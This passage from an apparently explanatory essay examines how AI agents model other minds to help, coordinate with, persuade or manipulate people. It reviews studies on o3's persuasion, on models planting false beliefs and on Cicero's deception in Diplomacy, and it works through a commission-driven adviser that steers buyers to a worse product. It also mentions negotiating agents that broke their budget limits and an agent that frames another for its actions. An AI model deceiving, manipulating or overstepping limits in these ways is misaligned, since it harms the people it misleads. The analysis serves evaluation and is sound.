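A machine can also influence people without reasoning about their beliefs. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in simple tasks, then trained a second network to steer the first towards particular choices. When they used the second network on real people, it shifted their behaviour in three experiments, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response and dealing with another player. The second network had only learned which inputs tend to lead to which choices, so a designer who looks for explicit reasoning about beliefs could miss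 this kind of influence.

### What the weaker side can do

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the weaker side can choose a strategy that limits its losses whatever the opponent does. In the game with two tables, Ann can always pick Right, which limits her loss to 2 a round, or 24 in all. If she trusts Ben's moves instead, she loses 2 in total to a simple Ben and 42 to a deeper Ben who misleads her. Assuming that a deeper Ben would predict that she always picks Right and take the full 24, she should ignore his moves only if she thinks the chance that he models her is above 55%.

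In games like matching pennies, randomising protects a player whose choices would otherwise be predictable. It doesn't help much in a negotiation, because a seller who accepts or refuses offers at random will turn down some good ones and take some bad ones.

A fixed commitment works better there because it doesn't depend on outguessing anyone. If the receiver in the ultimatum game always refuses less than 0.4, and the sender knows it, the sender's best choice is to offer 0.4. If the sender turns out to be random, the receiver misses only the offers of 0.3 and below, which make up 11% of what it would have earned, whereas after a false alarm in the ℵ-IPOMDP it loses every later offer. However, a sender who would have offered more than 0.4 no longer has a reason to, and one who needs to keep more than 0.6 will walk away. The program that runs a negotiating agent should enforce such limits itself,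 since some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers broke a budget that was only written in their instructions.

The weaker side can also get outside help. The sellers with Haiku agents couldn't tell from their own deals that they were losing money, but a list of prices for similar items might have shown it. Ann could have a stronger agent check each offer before she accepts. That agent could predict her reactions as well as the seller's, so she would need some reason to think it was working for her.

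## When better modelling helps cooperation and when it serves manipulation

An agent that can predict Ann's reactions well enough to advise her can also predict them well enough to mislead her. For both, it needs the probability of each response she might make to each action it might take.

### One prediction, two payoffs

An adviser that plans its advice picks the message m with the highest value of

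Σ P(r | m) × U(r),

where the sum runs over Ann's possible responses r, and U(r) is what the adviser gains from each. A better model of Ann improves P but leaves U unchanged.

Suppose product A is worth 10 to a buyer and product B is worth 2. She follows the adviser's recommendation with probability q and otherwise buys the other product. The adviser can support its recommendation with an argument about price or one about reliability. The argument that matters to this buyer works 90% of the time and the other works 10% of the time. An adviser that can't tell which argument matters to her picks at random, so q is 0.5. An adviser with a good model of her picks the one that matters, so q is 0.9.

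| What the adviser is rewarded for | Buyer's expected value, q = 0.5 | Buyer's expected value, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's benefit | 6 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 |
| Selling B | 6 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 |

Which adviser the buyer has makes a difference of 6.4 to her when the model is good, and no difference when it is poor.

An adviser could also raise q without modelling anyone, by writing well or by giving every buyer a long list of arguments. To find out whether modelling raised q, researchers need to change what the adviser knows or infers about the buyer and keep everything else the same.

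### Working out what a person wants

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, CLIPS, that makes such a comparison possible. In one of its tasks, a person in a maze wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. She says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS assumes that she has a plan for both of them, follows her own part, and mentions some of the assistant's part. It extends inverse planning with a factor for her words:

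P(gem | moves, words) ∝ P(gem) × P(moves | plan) × P(words | plan)

A language model supplies the last factor by estimating how likely she would be to use her sentence to describe steps in the plan. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the gems she might want. If she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both likely gems.

CLIPS has to leave out its own past actions when it infers the goal of the person it is helping. If it had been standing still and treated its inaction as part of her plan, it would conclude that she wanted a gem she could reach without help.

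The table shows results from 30 maze problems. Precision measures how much of the help that a method chose was the right help.

| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Precision | Length of plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Her words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Her moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction, no goal inferred | | 0.65 | 1.55 |
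| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | |

Modelling the person clearly caused the improvement here. The literal version also used a language model to interpret her instruction, but it didn't infer her goal, and its plans took 55% longer. The conditions were favourable, though. The plans were carried out with a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, there were only four goals, and CLIPS couldn't ask her which key she meant.

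If a designer replaced "lowest expected cost" with "highest", the same inference would make CLIPS good at getting in her way.

### Teammates who reason at different depths

Agents that work together also need to predict each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that language model agents may duplicate work or leave parts of a task undone if they model their teammates badly. For example, a task may stall because one agent needs a tool that another has, and neither realises they should talk.

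In 2023, Huao Li and colleagues had language models play a cooperative text game. Agents that kept a written account of their beliefs performed better and inferred their teammates' mental states more accurately. But a written account also helps an agent remember the state of the task, so the better performance may not have come from understanding teammates.

Reasoning more deeply about a partner can make coordination worse. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. A robot at depth 0 drives on. A robot at depth 1 expects the other to drive on, so it waits. A robot at depth 2 expects the other to wait, so it drives on. A depth-0 robot and a depth-1 robot get through safely, but if an engineer upgrades the depth-1 robot to depth 2, both drive on and collide.

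*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that mismatched depths of reasoning impair coordination between language model agents, because an agent reasons too little or too much about its partner. It proposes an agent that estimates its partner's depth from earlier rounds and uses the estimate to predict the partner's next action. The study tested this agent in a repeated matrix game, two navigation tasks and a cooking game, and found it effective.

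Suppose the robot in the doorway starts with even odds that its partner is at depth 0 or depth 1, and that a partner at either depth follows the rule for that depth 90% of the time. After seeing the partner drive on twice, the robot is 99% sure that the partner is at depth 0, so it waits. A shared rule, such as "the robot carrying a load goes first", would make the estimate unnecessary.

### Persuading a target that has to be asked

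Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a persuasion task in which giving more information can backfire. The task, MindGames, is unrelated to the logic test of the same name. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust and the speed of AI development, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target initially prefers C. Two of the missing facts would lead it to choose A, but all four would lead it to choose B.

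The target is a program that doesn't respond to flattery or persistence. It answers questions about its knowledge and preferences but volunteers nothing. The persuader can see these in the "shown" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition. A persuader that reveals facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games.

In the shown condition, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. The model revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions. When Moore and colleagues made it choose between asking and telling on every turn, it won 80% of 20 games in the hidden condition. It could evidently use the answers, but it rarely asked for them unless it was made to choose.

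Moore, Cooper and colleagues then tested the later model o3 and replaced the program with people in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). Some people played a role with assigned preferences, while others chose according to their own views. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, shown | o3, hidden | o3, shown |
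|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own views | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

o3 succeeded against the program only when it had information about the target. Against people playing a role, it won half of the hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. It revealed 4.4 facts per game, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. Given the same facts, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games, so careful selection of facts can't explain o3's success.

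Some of the other explanations are harmless. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, but a person could accept the persuader's. People also volunteered what they knew and wanted. They almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information. But when people had their own views, o3 could try to change what they valued. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

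The jump from 43% to 94% when o3 saw the target's survey answers suggests that data about an individual can make persuasion much more effective. However, the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the jump is not statistically significant under looser rules for excluding games.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without a causal understanding of minds. The results support the claim about persuasion, but the hidden condition also tests planning and memory. The success of o1-preview with the scaffold also suggests that failure in this condition may result only from not asking questions.

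### Changing beliefs without arguing

An agent can change what others believe without rhetoric, by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual false-belief test, which asks where Sally will look for her marble. They gave a model the goal of making Sally believe the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, it could have Sally watch the marble go into the basket, send her out, and then move the marble to the box.

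Each of the study's 600 tasks had up to three such goals, some of them about what one character believes another believes. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals came true and asked the model about it. The table shows results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about every belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
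| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models were far better at understanding the stories than at producing them, a clear case of literal theory of mind without functional theory of mind. GPT-5 did about equally well at both and was the only model to outperform the human participants.

Fluency can't explain these results, but a procedure such as "send people out before moving things" might explain some of them. The models' success also varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding, than people's did. The characters always went where the model sent them and never wondered why, so the tasks don't show whether a model could direct a suspicious person in the same way.

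Both models and people were better at bringing about true beliefs than false ones. This is only weak evidence of safety, although Slater and colleagues consider it a good sign. Creating a false belief is harder because the model has to hide something as well as show something, so we can't infer from the gap whether the model prefers honesty. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model tested.

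### Winning by volume

A large study suggests that AI persuades through the amount of information it gives rather than through insight into the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader. On political issues, the AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than did elite debaters, including former world champions. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said did not close the gap.

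The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly their length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

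This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't rule out that modelling matters too. The researchers never varied the number of claims on its own, and a persuader who must write less also has less room to answer a person's particular objections. They also didn't vary what the AI knew about each person, so the study can't measure how much that knowledge would add.

In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

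People were also poor at noticing false claims. Their suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's team tried to make Cicero, its Diplomacy program, honest by having the language model write messages that matched the moves Cicero was planning at the time. But Cicero could change its plan later, and it was designed to do well in the game, which didn't reward keeping promises for their own sake.

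In 2024, Peter Park and colleagues accused Cicero of premeditated deception. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack.

One defence of Cicero is that a message can be true when sent and become a broken promise later, if the plan changes. This works for some of the betrayals, but it is hard to apply to the North Sea, because Cicero's agreement with Germany came before the message. A better defence is that Diplomacy players expect to be deceived. That makes the deception fair within the game, but it doesn't support the claim that Cicero was honest.

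Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games with people and Cicero in 2024 and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. A designer who wants an honest agent therefore has to check whether its later moves match its promises, instead of relying on a rule about how it writes messages.

### What to examine in a system

A designer or evaluator should first establish whose payoff the system optimises. Suppose the adviser earns a commission of 3 on B and 1 on A, and also gives the buyer's benefit some weight w. It recommends B if 3 + 2w is more than 1 + 10w, which holds when w is below 0.25. With a weight of 0.2, the buyer still ends up with 2.8, the same as with a weight of zero. A small conflict of interest can therefore do as much harm as a large one when the choice is between two products. If the commissions were equal,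 any positive weight would lead the adviser to recommend A.

It also matters whether the other person can check what the system tells her. If the buyer looks up independent reviews half the time, and always picks A when she does, her expected value with the B-selling adviser rises from 2.8 to 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rarely noticed false claims, so her own sense of whether the adviser is truthful is probably a poor substitute for checking.

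She may be able to protect herself by modelling the adviser in return. If a share s of advisers are paid to sell B, always following advice is worth 10 − 8s and picking at random is worth 6, so she should follow advice only if fewer than half are paid to sell B. But if she never considers that an adviser might be misleading her, she won't find out from the advice alone.

Data about individuals can defeat both protections. An adviser that knows which buyers read reviews can recommend A to them and B to everyone else, and an evaluator who always reads the reviews will see only good advice. Evaluators should therefore test a system with many customer profiles, including those of trusting customers.

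Evaluators can measure how much personal data contribute to a system's success by giving it another person's profile and seeing how far its success drops. If it hardly drops, the system is relying on general persuasiveness, and limiting how many messages it sends may help more than limiting its data. A system may also have accurate information and not use it, like the car sellers who knew what the buyer wanted and got nothing in return.

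### Whether the skill is neutral

On one view, the ability to model others is neutral and only its use is good or bad. The adviser example supports this, since both advisers make the same prediction. Slater and colleagues describe an assistant that shows a user the latest flight data so that she realises a friend's plane will be late. They also describe an agent that arranges evidence so that another agent is blamed for the first agent's actions. Both the assistant and the blame-shifting agent have to predict what someone will conclude from the evidence, so removing that ability would also make the assistant less helpful.

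The opposing view is that the skill will mostly serve whoever pays for the system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give more influence to companies, campaigns and states that can afford the best systems, or to developers, who can decide which positions their models promote. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities compete with larger ones.

The adviser example shows that the disagreement depends on whether buyers can tell which adviser works for them. With commissions of 3 and 1, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 earns the seller an extra 0.8 per customer. The same improvement in an adviser that works for the buyer is worth 3.2 to her, so she should be willing to pay more for it than the seller would. But she has no reason to pay extra for the honest adviser if she can't tell the two apart, and participants in Anthropic's market trial couldn't tell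 from their deals whether they had the stronger agent. The seller can see from his sales figures what the better model earns him.
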